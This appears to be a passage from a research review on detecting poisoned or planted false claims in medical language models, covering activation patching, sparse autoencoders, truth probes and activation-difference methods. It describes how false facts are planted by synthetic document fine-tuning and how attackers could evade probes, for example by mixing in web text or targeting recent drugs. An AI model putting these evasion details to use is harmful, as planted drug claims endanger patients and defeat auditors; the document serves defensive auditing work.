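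Some of the findings concern how a model organises medical knowledge. In Llama 3.3 70B, drugs clustered better by medical specialty than by how they work in the body. Layer 37 showed a sharp break between patients aged 17 and 18, which probably reflects the distinction between teenagers and adults. An auditor might use such a break to choose questions, for instance ones that test whether the model's advice changes abruptly at 18 when it shouldn't.

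### Drug classes in two smaller models

A more focused experiment gives some support to the idea that early layers matter for drug knowledge. In *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models*, Khwaja, Chen and colleagues (2026) patched two 32-layer models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the Llama-based medical model OpenBioLLM-8B. Each prompt named a class of drugs and asked which of two compounds belonged to it. The corrupted prompt kept the compounds but changed the class, for example from "vasoconstrictor agents" (which narrow blood vessels) to "bronchoconstrictor agents" (which narrow the airways), so the right answer switched from A to B. The models answered 90% and 92% of the clean prompts correctly.

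The answer changed when the researchers patched the tokens naming the drug class in roughly the first ten layers. Some of this effect is built into the test, because in the earliest layers the activations at a word are little more than a numerical version of the word itself. Patching them there is close to typing the other drug class into the prompt. The result shows, as expected, that the network reads the class name early and that the answer depends on it, but not that those layers store the list of drugs in that class.

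Khwaja and colleagues also patched only the MLP blocks, which avoids part of this problem. Patching a single block had minimal effect, so they patched windows of about ten layers, nearly a third of the network, and again found the strongest effects near the start. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same difficulty with general facts, because each layer contributes so little that restoring one changes almost nothing. Patching windows this wide can distinguish early layers from late ones but can't identify a particular layer.

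In the masked diffusion models, the early effect was at the last token of the subject, as in earlier work on ordinary facts. For drug classes, however, it was unexpectedly strongest at tokens in the middle of the name. Khwaja and colleagues suggest that networks may handle drug classes differently from other facts. Another explanation is that two class names often differ in their middle tokens.

They then trained simple classifiers on the activations to tell opposite drug classes apart. The classifiers were almost perfect when they could use the whole class name, even with the values from before the first layer, when the network has only looked up each token and has not yet processed the sentence. One test compared "adrenergic alpha-agonists" with "adrenergic alpha-antagonists". These names contain different tokens, so a classifier could separate them without any knowledge of pharmacology.

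Tracing can also pick up things that are not facts. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) examined a pattern that earlier researchers had taken as a sign of factual recall, in which MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve the fact and attention then copies it to the output. The paper found that the pattern also appeared for grammatical regularities and was absent for many facts.

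### Splitting activations into features

A layer is a very coarse unit, because its activations at any moment reflect many things at once, such as the drug, the patient's age, the grammar of the sentence and the language. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small additional network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. It rewrites each list of activations x as a sum:

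x ≈ x₀ + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M.

Each d is a fixed pattern of activations, called a feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is present. Training penalises the autoencoder for reproducing x inaccurately and for using many features at once, so most f values are zero for any given token. Researchers then name a feature after looking at the texts that activate it.

In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained autoencoders on activations from layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models, using only medical text (about 195,000 exam questions and similar items). The autoencoders had between about 16,000 and one million features, and explained roughly 15% to 20% more of the variation in the activations than general-purpose ones of similar size. Their features were also more medical, and included infectious mononucleosis, fractures of the femur, the hair cells of the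 inner ear, and statements that something has no effect. When tested on medical text, the general-purpose autoencoder had features for the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an".

All of these features represent topics, words or kinds of statement, not claims. "Metformin is safe in severe kidney impairment" and "metformin is unsafe in severe kidney impairment" would presumably activate the same features for the drug and the disease. They might differ in a general feature for danger, but that feature would also be active for thousands of other drugs. One of the medical features responded to "prolapse" in both the heart valve and the uterus. It didn't represent a medical concept, and O'Neill and colleagues call it the "lapse feature".

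An autoencoder can also miss information that the model has stored. O'Neill and colleagues cite an earlier study of Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list every London borough, but an autoencoder with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. If an auditor finds no feature for a rare drug, the model may still have stored a good deal about it.

### Doubts about sparse autoencoders

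Even where a feature exists, it may be no more useful than a simpler tool. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) built 113 classification tasks, such as recognising whether a sentence is grammatical, and trained classifiers called probes to solve them from a model's activations. Some probes used an autoencoder's features and others used the raw activations. On average, adding the feature-based probes to the available methods brought no improvement, even when training data was scarce or some labels were wrong.

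The comparison depended heavily on how good the simpler probes were. The feature-based probes won 19.6% of the time when they could use every token in the text and the simpler probes could use only the last one. This fell to 8.7% after the researchers gave the simpler probes access to the whole text as well. They describe their study as one carefully tested data point, not a case against autoencoders in general.

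In one example, a feature that detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English did not respond to its French translation. This is a concern for anyone who wants to track a drug through a network, because a feature for "metformin" might similarly miss Glucophage, a brand name for the same drug.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes two reasons why a feature can be inactive when its concept is present. The autoencoder may have split the concept among several features, or a more specialised feature may have absorbed part of it. For example, a feature for diabetes drugs might activate for most of them but not for metformin, because metformin has its own feature. An auditor who checked only the general feature would wrongly conclude that the network hadn't represented metformin as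 a diabetes drug.

Changing a feature to see whether the answer changes can also mislead, though it seems more convincing. The survey describes an experiment in which researchers patched a direction made of two parts. One part tracked the concept but had no connection to the output, while the other could affect the output but was normally inactive. Patching joined the two and changed the answer by a route the model did not use on its own.

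Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend an ordinary probe when the researcher already knows what to look for. Autoencoders are more attractive for exploration, where one set of features can serve many questions. A medical audit could use them to look for unexpected topics in the activations, such as cancer features that become active whenever the text mentions aspirin.

The best evidence that autoencoder features matter in clinical work concerns whole branches of medicine. In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) took 8,617 hospital discharge notes that professional coders had labelled with a diagnosis, and grouped the diagnoses into 17 broad chapters, such as diseases of the circulatory system. They then searched eleven Qwen and Gemma models for features that distinguished the chapters. In the Qwen models, the best single feature ranked a note from its own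 chapter above a note from another chapter 80% to 92% of the time. Strengthening the patterns for these chapters also gave the Qwen models 1.1 to 2.3 more correct diagnoses per hundred cases.

These features worked almost equally well at nearly every depth, starting in the earliest layers. That is hard to reconcile with a map that places diseases in a few particular layers. The two results may reflect different things, since once one layer adds information about a patient's heart disease to the activations, it can remain there through the rest of the network. If so, an auditor who can read a topic from a layer has learned very little about where the model stores it.

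Vaidyanathan and colleagues chose broad chapters partly because they doubted that the models' activations would separate thousands of detailed diagnoses. Short texts were also a problem. In the Qwen models, an average of only two to three of a chapter's ten best features responded to a disease name alone. A one-line claim about a drug is much closer in length to a disease name than to a discharge note.

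### One claim about one drug

Tracing can start from a single claim. In *Editing Factual Knowledge and Explanatory Ability of Medical Large Language Models*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024) did this for questions such as "What diseases can amoxicillin treat?" They added random noise to the numbers representing "amoxicillin", which made the correct answer, tonsillitis, less probable. Then they restored the original activations at one token and one layer at a time and recorded how far the probability recovered. This takes 320 runs for a ten-token question in a 32-layer model. The recoveries show how much each layer matters for that claim.

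However, different claims can have similar profiles. Xu and colleagues' editing method relies on similar questions having similar profiles, so that a correction carries over to other wordings. The profile for metformin and kidney disease might therefore look much like the profile for another drug with the same warning. To isolate the claim, an auditor would need to compare its profile with those for the same warning on other drugs and for other facts about metformin, then identify what is specific to it. Khwaja and colleagues tested only drug classes and name individual drugs as a task for future research.

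The layers where a piece of knowledge appears can depend on how the prompt expresses it. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced general rules in three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. The effect peaked in earlier layers when the prompt gave a rule as a formula or a description than when it gave a specific instance. If medical rules behave the same way, an auditor could locate the same knowledge in different layers when prompting with "metformin is contraindicated below an eGFR of 30" and with the case of a patient whose eGFR is 22.

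False claims also need different prompts from true ones. A model that has learned the false claim about metformin approves the drug both for a patient with an eGFR of 22, for whom it is unsafe, and for one with an eGFR of 90, for whom kidney function is no obstacle. LD therefore barely changes between this natural pair of prompts, and the patching formula again divides by almost zero. The auditor would have to find a pair that changes the model's answer, perhaps by keeping the same patient and substituting a drug that the model correctly rejects.

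*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that tracing a fact is a poor guide to which layer to edit, so even a successful trace does not establish where to make a repair.

An auditor who has a clean earlier version of a suspect model could try Sun and colleagues' approach, copying weights from the suspect model into the earlier one, one component at a time, until the false claim appears. This comes closest to showing where the later training stored the claim. It would work best if that training had changed only a few components, as direct weight editing does. Ordinary fine-tuning usually makes small changes throughout the network, so copying any single component may not be enough to reproduce the claim.

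## Whether a planted claim looks different inside the network

Knowing which layers an answer depends on doesn't tell an auditor how the answer got into the model, but the activations might still help. Suppose a model approves metformin for the patient with an eGFR of 22. If its activations for that statement resemble those for statements it treats as false, the answer conflicts with other information stored in the model, which would be a good reason to suspect tampering. If they resemble those for true statements, the claim could be an ordinary error or a planted claim that the model now treats as true, and the auditor can't tell which.

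### How a truth probe works

A truth probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether a statement is true. To train one, researchers collect statements they know to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and the same sentence with another country. They run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer, usually at the last token, because by then the network has processed the whole sentence. If h is this list of activations, the most common kind of probe computes

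p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

Here w is a list of weights, one per activation, w·h is the sum of each activation times its weight, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b, but not the model, until p is close to 1 for most true statements and close to 0 for most false ones. If w·h + b is 2 for a new statement, p is 0.88, and if it is −2, p is 0.12. Researchers then test the probe on statements left out of training. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), for instance, uses 70% of each dataset for training and 30% for testing.

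To build an even simpler kind of probe, researchers average the activations for the true statements, subtract the average for the false ones, and use the difference as w. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared four kinds of probe and found this one reasonably accurate, though less so than the kind in the formula. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers.

The labels come from people, which causes trouble when the model has stored nothing about whether a statement is true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested probes on 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion weights. Some of their statements came from the DrugBank database and said which drug treats which disease. Others were false (that zolpidem, a sleeping pill, treats angina) or concerned things that don't exist, such as the drug Alostat and the disease candigemia. The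 usual probes often confidently classified statements about invented things as true or false, even though the researchers had given them a way to return no verdict. A new probe that learned "neither" as a third class, and used every token instead of only the last, did better, including on subjects outside its training data.

An auditor should first test a probe on claims about invented drugs. If the probe classifies many of them as true, the auditor can conclude very little when it also classifies a claim about a rare but real drug as true.

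### Truth probes on medical exam questions

The most direct test of truth probes in medicine is *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026). The researchers paired each of 500 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam, with its correct answer and one wrong answer. They asked four open models, with 2 to 8 billion weights, whether each answer was medically correct, and recorded the activations at the end of the question. They trained the probes on 400 of the questions and tested them on the other 100.

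The researchers measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The probes averaged 0.775, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. With a fixed cutoff of p = 0.5, they classified 64% to 74% of the statements correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The probes are therefore far too inaccurate to determine whether any one claim about a drug is true.

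The researchers then changed one thing at a time. The table shows how far AUROC fell on average.

| What changed | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | −0.03 |
| Writing style (patient's wording, clinical notes, casual chat) | −0.10 |
| Different exam: medical questions from MMLU | −0.12 |
| Different exam: MedMCQA, from Indian entrance exams | −0.21 |

The probes trained on MedQA did only slightly better than guessing on MedMCQA. Probes trained on MedMCQA's own questions scored about 0.77, so the activations did carry the information, but not in the form the MedQA probes had learned. Rewriting MedMCQA questions to look like MedQA questions made no difference. By elimination, Mishra and colleagues suspect that the MedQA probes failed because the two exams' wrong answers are written differently. This fits the argument of *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) that probes depend on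 a superficial resemblance to the text they learned from. That is a problem for an auditor, because an attacker's false claims needn't resemble any exam's wrong answers.

The scores are also hard to use. For Llama-3-8B, the cutoff that best separated correct claims from incorrect ones was 0.64 for textbook wording, 0.97 for a patient's wording and 0.04 for casual chat. An auditor could use the scores to rank similarly worded claims, but a score of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance that a claim is true. The probes also tended to reject correct sentences that contained an explicit negation, as many drug warnings do.

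The probes did at least as well on rare diseases as on common ones, so targeting a rare disease might not do much to help an attacker avoid detection. But the sample was small, and a keyword search had picked out the rare diseases.

For the two larger models, the researchers could do about as well without a probe, by asking the model whether the answer was correct and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". A probe is worth the extra work mainly if a model's activations indicate something different from its answers. There is little reason to expect that on ordinary exam questions, but it might happen with a claim that someone has trained into a finished model.

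### False facts planted with synthetic documents

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted false facts and then looked for such a disagreement. They planted the facts mainly by synthetic document fine-tuning. For each false fact, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true, with background, reasons and consequences. A language model turned this description into 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, each about 500 tokens long. The researchers then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. The web pages, and a marker at the start of each synthetic document, kept the model from bringing up the planted fact in unrelated answers.

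They did this for 24 false facts, usually one per copy of the model. Nine were absurd, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Five were subtler technical claims, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. Five concerned events before the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its original training data ended, and five concerned events after it. One of the false recent events was that an FDA advisory committee voted 12–0 for Relyvrio, a treatment for the nerve disease ALS, because of impressive trial results. In reality, the approval was controversial, and the drug was later taken off the market.

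Generating the documents cost about $80 per fact. A model usually began to give the false answers after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, many more than the 250 that planted a trigger in Souly and colleagues' experiment. That fits the suspicion that false facts need more documents than triggers, though the two experiments differ in too many ways for a close comparison.

The researchers put a line at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The model then learned the absurd facts less strongly, but the warning had little or no effect on how it learned the others. When asked directly, the model identified such documents as untrustworthy, but it had still learned the facts from them. So the admission in one of the bixonimania papers might not have kept a model from learning the claim.

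The planted facts affected more than direct answers. A model trained to state that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used the higher temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven. Most of the facts also persisted when the researchers told the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense, and when a second model argued against the false fact over four turns. Neither challenge had much effect except on some of the absurd facts. Extra reasoning didn't help either when the researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-32B, which is trained to reason before answering. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) cautions that this method of planting facts sometimes fails, especially for implausible claims.

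The researchers also tried stating the false fact in the model's instructions, which worked until someone challenged the model, and editing the weights directly, which worked poorly throughout. The poor result from weight editing may not apply to medical triples. The method is designed to link one subject to one object, as in a false claim about what aspirin treats, but the facts in this study were whole stories that the researchers had to break into single sentences.

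### What ordinary probes found

Slocum and colleagues examined how the planted facts looked inside the network by training truth probes on activations from layer 35 of the 70B model. For training, they used true and false statements that were unrelated to the planted facts. Each statement gave the category something belonged to, such as whether a Colombian airline was a company or an artist.

The researchers then wrote questions about each planted fact, with one true and one false answer per question, and applied the probe to the model's activations for both answers. They counted the planted fact as successful only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false. The probe usually did so for most facts apart from the absurd ones, so an auditor who relied on an ordinary probe would have found nothing odd.

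The probe also mostly classified the false answer as true when the false fact was only in the model's instructions and the weights hadn't changed. A probe therefore responds to what the prompt asserts as well as to what the weights store, so an auditor has to remove any hidden instructions and retrieved documents before using a probe. Telling the model to scrutinise what it had learned helped to separate the two cases, because it lowered the probe's scores more for facts in the instructions than for facts planted by training.

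### A stricter test

Ordinary probes might miss a trace that only planted claims have, so the researchers trained a second set of probes to look for one. They planted 20 false facts and 20 true facts in one smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, using 40,000 synthetic documents for each. They also chose 20 other subjects and planted nothing about them. Using activations from layer 15, they trained a probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of these 60 subjects, then tested it on statements about the one left out. They repeated this with different subjects left out.

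| Kind of false fact | Example | Did the stricter probes detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Absurd | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |
| Subtle | Roman concrete absorbs methane to repair itself | Yes |
| Event before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | Missed 3 of 5 |
| Event after the knowledge cutoff | Syria's government crushed the uprising of December 2024 | Missed all |

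The probes missed the planted claims that conflicted least with what the original model had stored. The model had stored nothing about events after its training cutoff, so false claims about them contradicted nothing. The recent events from before the cutoff had probably appeared in its training data, but much less often than gravity.

Even the successful probes would be hard to use in an audit. They could detect a planted falsehood about concrete because they had been trained on labeled examples of other falsehoods planted in the same model. An auditor who suspects that a hospital's model contains one planted claim has no such examples. The auditor could plant false claims in a copy of the model and train a probe on those, but an attacker's documents might leave different traces. The table's results are probably an upper limit on what this kind of probe can do, at least at the one layer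 tested.

### Why a detectable claim may still be a firm one

The stricter probes detected the subtle planted facts, even though the model mostly stood by them when challenged and used them in its work. A probe's ability to pick out a planted claim therefore doesn't show that the model regards the claim as false. Slocum and colleagues warn that "distinguishability does not necessarily imply disbelief".

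A probe can separate two sets of activations by any consistent difference between them, not only by whether the claims are true. All the planted falsehoods came from documents written by a language model, and the probed model learned them after everything else. If the probes had only had to distinguish planted falsehoods from ordinary knowledge, they could have succeeded by detecting synthetic text or recent training.

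This is why the researchers also planted true facts, using the same method. A probe that treated every trace of synthetic documents as a sign of falsehood would have misclassified those 20 true facts. They also left one subject out each time so that a probe couldn't succeed by memorising the subjects. When the researchers removed the true planted facts, the probes got better at detecting false accounts of recent events, which suggests that the synthetic documents do leave a trace. The probes still largely missed two of the five false accounts, and all the false events from after the cutoff.

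The true facts don't control for everything. To find out what such a probe was using, the researchers broke it down into features with a sparse autoencoder. Some features were related to falsehood, such as those for false geography and conspiracy theories, but others had little to do with it. The probe was more likely to classify statements as false if they activated a feature for hypothetical scenarios, such as hitting a baseball pitched at 90% of the speed of light, and as true if they activated features for normal or cautious things.

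The researchers traced this partly to tone. Their documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages did, presumably because the false facts conflicted with what the writing model had learned. Documents about true facts would be less likely to use such words. Because of this tone, a model trained on the documents often named the planted fact when asked whether it had any surprising beliefs. A careful attacker could edit those words out.

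A probe may also miss a difference between a planted claim and true ones that another layer or a more complex classifier might reveal. Mishra and colleagues found that a small neural network did only slightly better than an ordinary probe on exam questions, but the wrong answers in that test had not been planted.

### What this suggests about false drug claims

No one seems to have tried truth probes on false medical claims planted in a model, so the following is an inference. A plausible false drug interaction probably resembles the cases the probes missed. An attacker might plant the claim that a new migraine drug is safe to take with warfarin. If the drug reached the market after the model's knowledge cutoff, the model has stored nothing that contradicts the claim, just as it had stored nothing about an uprising in December 2024. The same may be true of two older drugs that few articles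 mention together. Models also seem to store contraindications poorly, as they did in Rayeed and colleagues' tests, so they would often have little stored knowledge that contradicts a planted claim about one.

By contrast, the claim "metformin is safe in severe kidney impairment" contradicts a warning in drug labels, guidelines and textbooks. This claim may be closer to the Roman concrete example and easier to detect.

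Some evidence supports sorting claims this way. Across the 24 facts, the probability that the original model gave to the false answer was a fairly good predictor of how well the planting worked, accounting for about 60% of the variation on most measures. An auditor with a clean predecessor of the model could compute the same probability for any suspicious claim. If that probability is high, a reassuring probe result on the later model should be given very little weight.

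Probes might do better than suggested here, because drug interactions are technical claims and the stricter probes detected the technical falsehoods. It's hard to say whether that category is the better comparison, because there were only about five facts in each of these categories, and one drug among them.

### When false statements displace a correct answer

In Slocum and colleagues' main experiments, every synthetic document supported the false fact. But an attacker who contaminates a medical dataset usually can't remove the correct statements, so the model trains on both. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka varied the mix of true and false statements. They took 52 well-known facts and gave each a plausible false alternative, such as "narcolepsy" instead of "insomnia" for the inability to sleep. They wrote statements about these facts in styles such as news reports, forum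 posts and encyclopedia entries, and continued the pre-training of four Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion weights) on these statements alone.

The middle column of the table shows how often the models then gave the false answer. The last column, for the 3-billion-weight model, shows the average logit of the correct answer minus that of the false answer, at or near the last layer. A negative number means the false answer had the higher logit on average.

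| False share of the training statements | False answers | Average preference near the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | +3 to +4 |
| 50% | 27–33% | −1.5 |
| 90% | over 55% | −4.5 |
| 100% | over 55% | −7.3 |

The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from 50% to 100%, but the results support that figure only for the two highest shares. The proportion of answers that matched neither option changed little, staying between about a quarter and a third at every share. Adding more false statements mainly turned correct answers into false ones and didn't make the models noticeably less certain, so an auditor who looks for hesitation as a sign of poisoning would probably miss it.

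The shares aren't comparable with the tiny fractions in experiments on pre-training data, because here the models were trained only on this subject. In a real medical update with millions of papers, half the statements about one drug might still be false, but all the statements about that drug would make up very little of the training data.

Models often kept a correct answer through a long stretch of training and then switched within a short one. When the training data contained only false statements, the first clear shift came after about 1,000 training steps, or at most a million tokens. A developer who tests a model only at the start and end of an update would see that an answer had changed, but not which part of the data changed it. Saving and testing intermediate versions would help narrow down which part was responsible.

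For a while, the poisoned models could also generate explanations that supported their answers. Soon after the switch, one generated the explanation that helium's atomic number is 4 because it has four protons (it has two). After more training, the false answers remained but the explanations became repetitive and incoherent. Questions in Russian produced vaguer answers than questions in English, the language of the training text, so asking in another language might reveal that something is wrong. This may not work for every attack, because the facts that Slocum and colleagues planted in English affected answers just as strongly in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

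A loss of general ability is a poor sign of this kind of poisoning. In the 3-billion-parameter model at least, most of the sharp fall on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, seems to come from training on such narrow text, although the paper attributes the fall to the false statements. The model's score fell by 0.12 to 0.16 on average with poisoned data and by 0.15 to 0.17 late in training with clean data.

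### The layers where the answer reverses

To find where the false answer took over, the researchers took the activations at the last token of the question from each layer and put them through the model's final output step, skipping the remaining layers. This gave a provisional answer at every layer. The 3-billion-weight model, which has 36 layers, showed little average preference between the true and false answers through the middle layers, and clearly favoured the false ones only in about the last twelve. When asked which animal runs fastest, the poisoned model favoured "cheetah" until layer 26, favoured neither answer around layer 28, and strongly favoured "tiger" by the end. Not every fact switched this late. The false answer "okapi" overtook "zebra" at layer 9.

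*Layer of Truth* suggests, on weak evidence, that the poisoned model still retrieves the correct fact and then loses it before the output. If so, an auditor might recover the original answer from the network's middle layers. But "Cheetah" had its largest lead, about 18, before the first layer, where the activations at the last token represent only that token and contain nothing about the question. That lead can't come from knowledge about animals, which makes the leads in the next few layers suspect as well. Answers read from middle layers are also unreliable in general, because those layers prepare information for later layers rather than produce the next word. Any answer, true or false, may become visible mainly in the last layers.

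A second method also pointed to the late layers. The researchers switched off attention heads one at a time and found that a few accounted for most of the effect on the preference. In the 3-billion-weight model, these heads were mostly in the later layers, but in the smallest model one was in layer 1.

### Restoring the correct answer with a clean model

The researchers also tried to restore the correct answers by activation patching, which meant copying a clean version's activations at the last token into the poisoned model, one layer at a time. This restored at most 56.8% of the flipped answers, and worked best in the last few layers, roughly 29 to 36 in the 3-billion-weight model and 19 to 24 in the smallest.

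Successful patching this late in the network is weak evidence about what the poisoned weights still store. By then the clean model has almost finished computing its answer, so copying its activations is nearly the same as copying the answer itself. Patching an early layer is a better test because the poisoned model then has to compute most of the answer itself, and patching there had hardly any effect.

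The paper also concludes that strongly flipped facts resist restoration more. It reports correlations of −0.58 and −0.74 between a poisoned model's preference and the gain from patching. If the preference is the correct answer's logit minus the false one's, as elsewhere in the paper, these negative correlations mean that patching moved the most strongly flipped facts furthest. Those facts could still be harder to restore because they had further to go, but the correlations don't show that.

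The main limitation for an auditor is that patching requires a clean model. An auditor who has one can ask both versions the metformin question and compare the answers without patching. Patching might then help narrow down which layers the later training affected. It changes the activations for a single run and leaves the poisoned weights unchanged, so the next user who asks about metformin gets the false answer again.

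## Searching for tampering when the false claim is unknown

Most of the methods described so far start from a claim that the auditor already has in mind, but often the auditor has none. A hospital that downloads a medical model may only suspect tampering, and a planted claim could concern any of thousands of drugs. If the hospital also has a clean earlier version of the model, an auditor can first look for what the later training changed and then check whether those changes introduced false claims.

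### Comparing answers before and after an update

Two versions of a model share many of their mistakes. If the earlier version already approved metformin for the patient with an eGFR of 22, the later training didn't introduce that error, so the auditor can set it aside and focus on the answers that changed.

Take the earlier illustration, in which someone has planted 10 of a model's 10,000 medical claims. Suppose the attacker did this during an update, which flipped the model's answers on 9 of those 10 claims and on 1% of the 9,990 others. The planted share of the flipped answers is

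9 / (9 + 0.01 × 9,990) = 9 / 108.9 ≈ 8%.

Without the predecessor, about 0.6% of the flagged claims were planted, so the auditor would examine about 170 of them, on average, to find a planted one. With the predecessor, the average falls to about 12 flipped answers.

The auditor can narrow the list further by checking the flipped answers against a reference source. A good update corrects many wrong answers, and the auditor can discard those flips. If 80 of the roughly 100 unplanted flips were corrections, about 29 flips would remain, and 9 of them (31%) would be planted claims.

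The result depends heavily on the assumption that the update flips only 1% of the unplanted answers. If it flipped 10%, the planted share before any reference check would be 0.9%, hardly better than with no predecessor. In the discharge-note experiment described earlier, clean fine-tuning raised Llama-2 70B's rate of vaccine recommendations by 79 percentage points, so an update containing millions of papers could easily flip more than 1% of a model's answers.

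Counting flips also misses claims that moved without flipping, as in the earlier insulin example. An auditor who can see token probabilities can compute the log-likelihood difference for each claim in both versions and start with the claims where that difference fell the most.

This works only for claims on the auditor's list. A list of ten thousand claims covers a tiny fraction of the possible medical triples, so a planted claim about a rare drug would probably not be on it.

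### Reading the subject of the training from activations

An auditor who has the model's weights from before and after the later training can look for the subject of that training without asking about any claim. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Activation Difference Lens, which does this using text unrelated to the training.

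The researchers run both versions on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text. At a layer halfway through the network, they record the activations for each of the first five tokens. They subtract the earlier version's activations from the later version's and average the result over all the texts:

δⱼ = average of (hⱼ after training − hⱼ before training).

Here hⱼ is the list of activations at token j, so there are five average differences. They often reveal the subject of the training. This is surprising, since one would not expect training on cake recipes to change how a model processes the opening of a random web page.

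One way to interpret a difference is to turn it into words. The researchers give the model a prompt in which each word repeats, such as "man → man" and "hello → hello", followed by a question mark. They replace the activations at the question mark with a scaled copy of the difference and record which words the model is most likely to produce next. For a model trained on false baking advice, the likely words included "Culinary" and the Korean word for "art". Across the kinds of model in the study, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training, counting only the best of the five token positions for each model.

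The second way is to steer the model, which means adding the scaled difference to its activations at every token while it writes. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered baking model wrote about a cake-baking method. A model trained on risky financial advice responded to the same request with advice on high-growth stocks.

Minder and colleagues suspect that these traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the network can predict the documents slightly better by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they removed the difference from the later model's activations. All three models tested then predicted the training documents worse, but two predicted ordinary web text better, which suggests that constantly representing the training topic had been hurting those predictions.

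### What the test models had learned

The study used 33 test models, built from seven language models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, the method that Slocum and colleagues used. There were five sets of false facts, and each set was taught separately to four language models. Six other test models were trained on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. Another six had learned to play a word-guessing game around a secret word, and the last had learned a preference for cats.

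One set of false facts concerned the ALS drug Relyvrio. The documents claimed that the FDA's advisory committee had voted 12–0 in favor of the drug and that the FDA had then sped up its approval. They also claimed that patients taking it in a phase 3 trial had 37% less functional decline than those on a placebo and a median survival 6.2 months longer. They described the side effects as mostly mild stomach and bowel problems. A doctor might well find this account believable.

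To measure how much the differences reveal, the researchers gave them to a GPT-5 agent that could also question both versions of the test model. The agent had to describe what the later training was about, and a second language model graded its description from 1 to 5. For the false facts, the agent only had to identify the rough topic to get a 2. To get a 4, it had to give about a quarter of the key facts in general terms, or at least a tenth of them exactly.

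| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| 50 questions, no activation differences | 39% | 1% |

The agent in the last row could also compare the model's answers with those of a clean predecessor. It mostly failed because it didn't know what to ask about, and the auditor with 10,000 claims has the same problem.

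The paper's abstract reports a gain of more than twofold for the broad subject and over thirtyfold for specific details. The second figure is fragile because its denominator is 1%, which can be only a couple of successes. In a single run with a weaker agent, the agent reached a grade of 4 for 6% of the models with plain questioning and for 60% with the activation differences. That gain is only tenfold, even though the weaker agent did twice as well with the differences as the stronger one had.

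Even a grade of 2 would be useful in an audit. If the differences pointed to ALS drugs, the auditor could write several hundred questions about these drugs and put them to both versions. The medical-advice models are less encouraging. With no questions allowed, the agent reliably noticed bad training data or odd behaviour in only three of the six bad-advice models. An agent that merely recognised the subject as medicine got a 2, but if a company openly sold the model as medical, the auditor would already know the subject.

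The experiment also doesn't give a false-alarm rate for poisoning, because the agent was asked to describe the training, not to decide whether someone had tampered with it. If a hospital had legitimately fine-tuned a model on cardiology notes, the agent would presumably still get a clear reading of "cardiology".

The predecessor doesn't have to be the version just before the suspect training. For the false facts, the agent did about as well when the researchers compared the final model with the base model, even though the difference then also included all the training that turned the base model into a chatbot. A hospital could therefore use a public base model if the company won't share a later version.

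### How ordinary text hides the trace

Minder and colleagues then mixed ordinary web pages into the 40,000 false documents. Adding just 4,000 pages weakened the traces considerably. With equal numbers of each, no agent averaged more than 2. With two web pages for every false document, the steered text was barely closer to the false documents than normal output was.

An attacker could easily mix in web pages too. The mixing weakened the false facts somewhat, especially in the smallest Llama model, where the trace had vanished after the first 4,000 pages. The false facts weakened much less in the other two models. Slocum and colleagues trained on equal numbers of false documents and web pages, and their planted facts mostly survived challenges. The Activation Difference Lens would probably have revealed little about those models, though nobody seems to have checked.

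Mixing was less effective at hiding bad advice. When the researchers mixed the advice with unrelated chats, the agent still did better with the activation differences than with 50 plain questions. The models also kept misbehaving.

A real medical update contains a mixture of data even when nobody is trying to hide anything. The researchers found no clear traces of training as broad as turning a base model into a chatbot. They found only faint traces in a model that other researchers had adapted to biomedical images, and in two similar models for food and satellite pictures. If a model were trained on 16 million medical abstracts and a few hundred false documents about one drug, the average difference would most likely reflect the abstracts. The method is better suited to a small fine-tuning job in which the poisoned examples make up most of the data.

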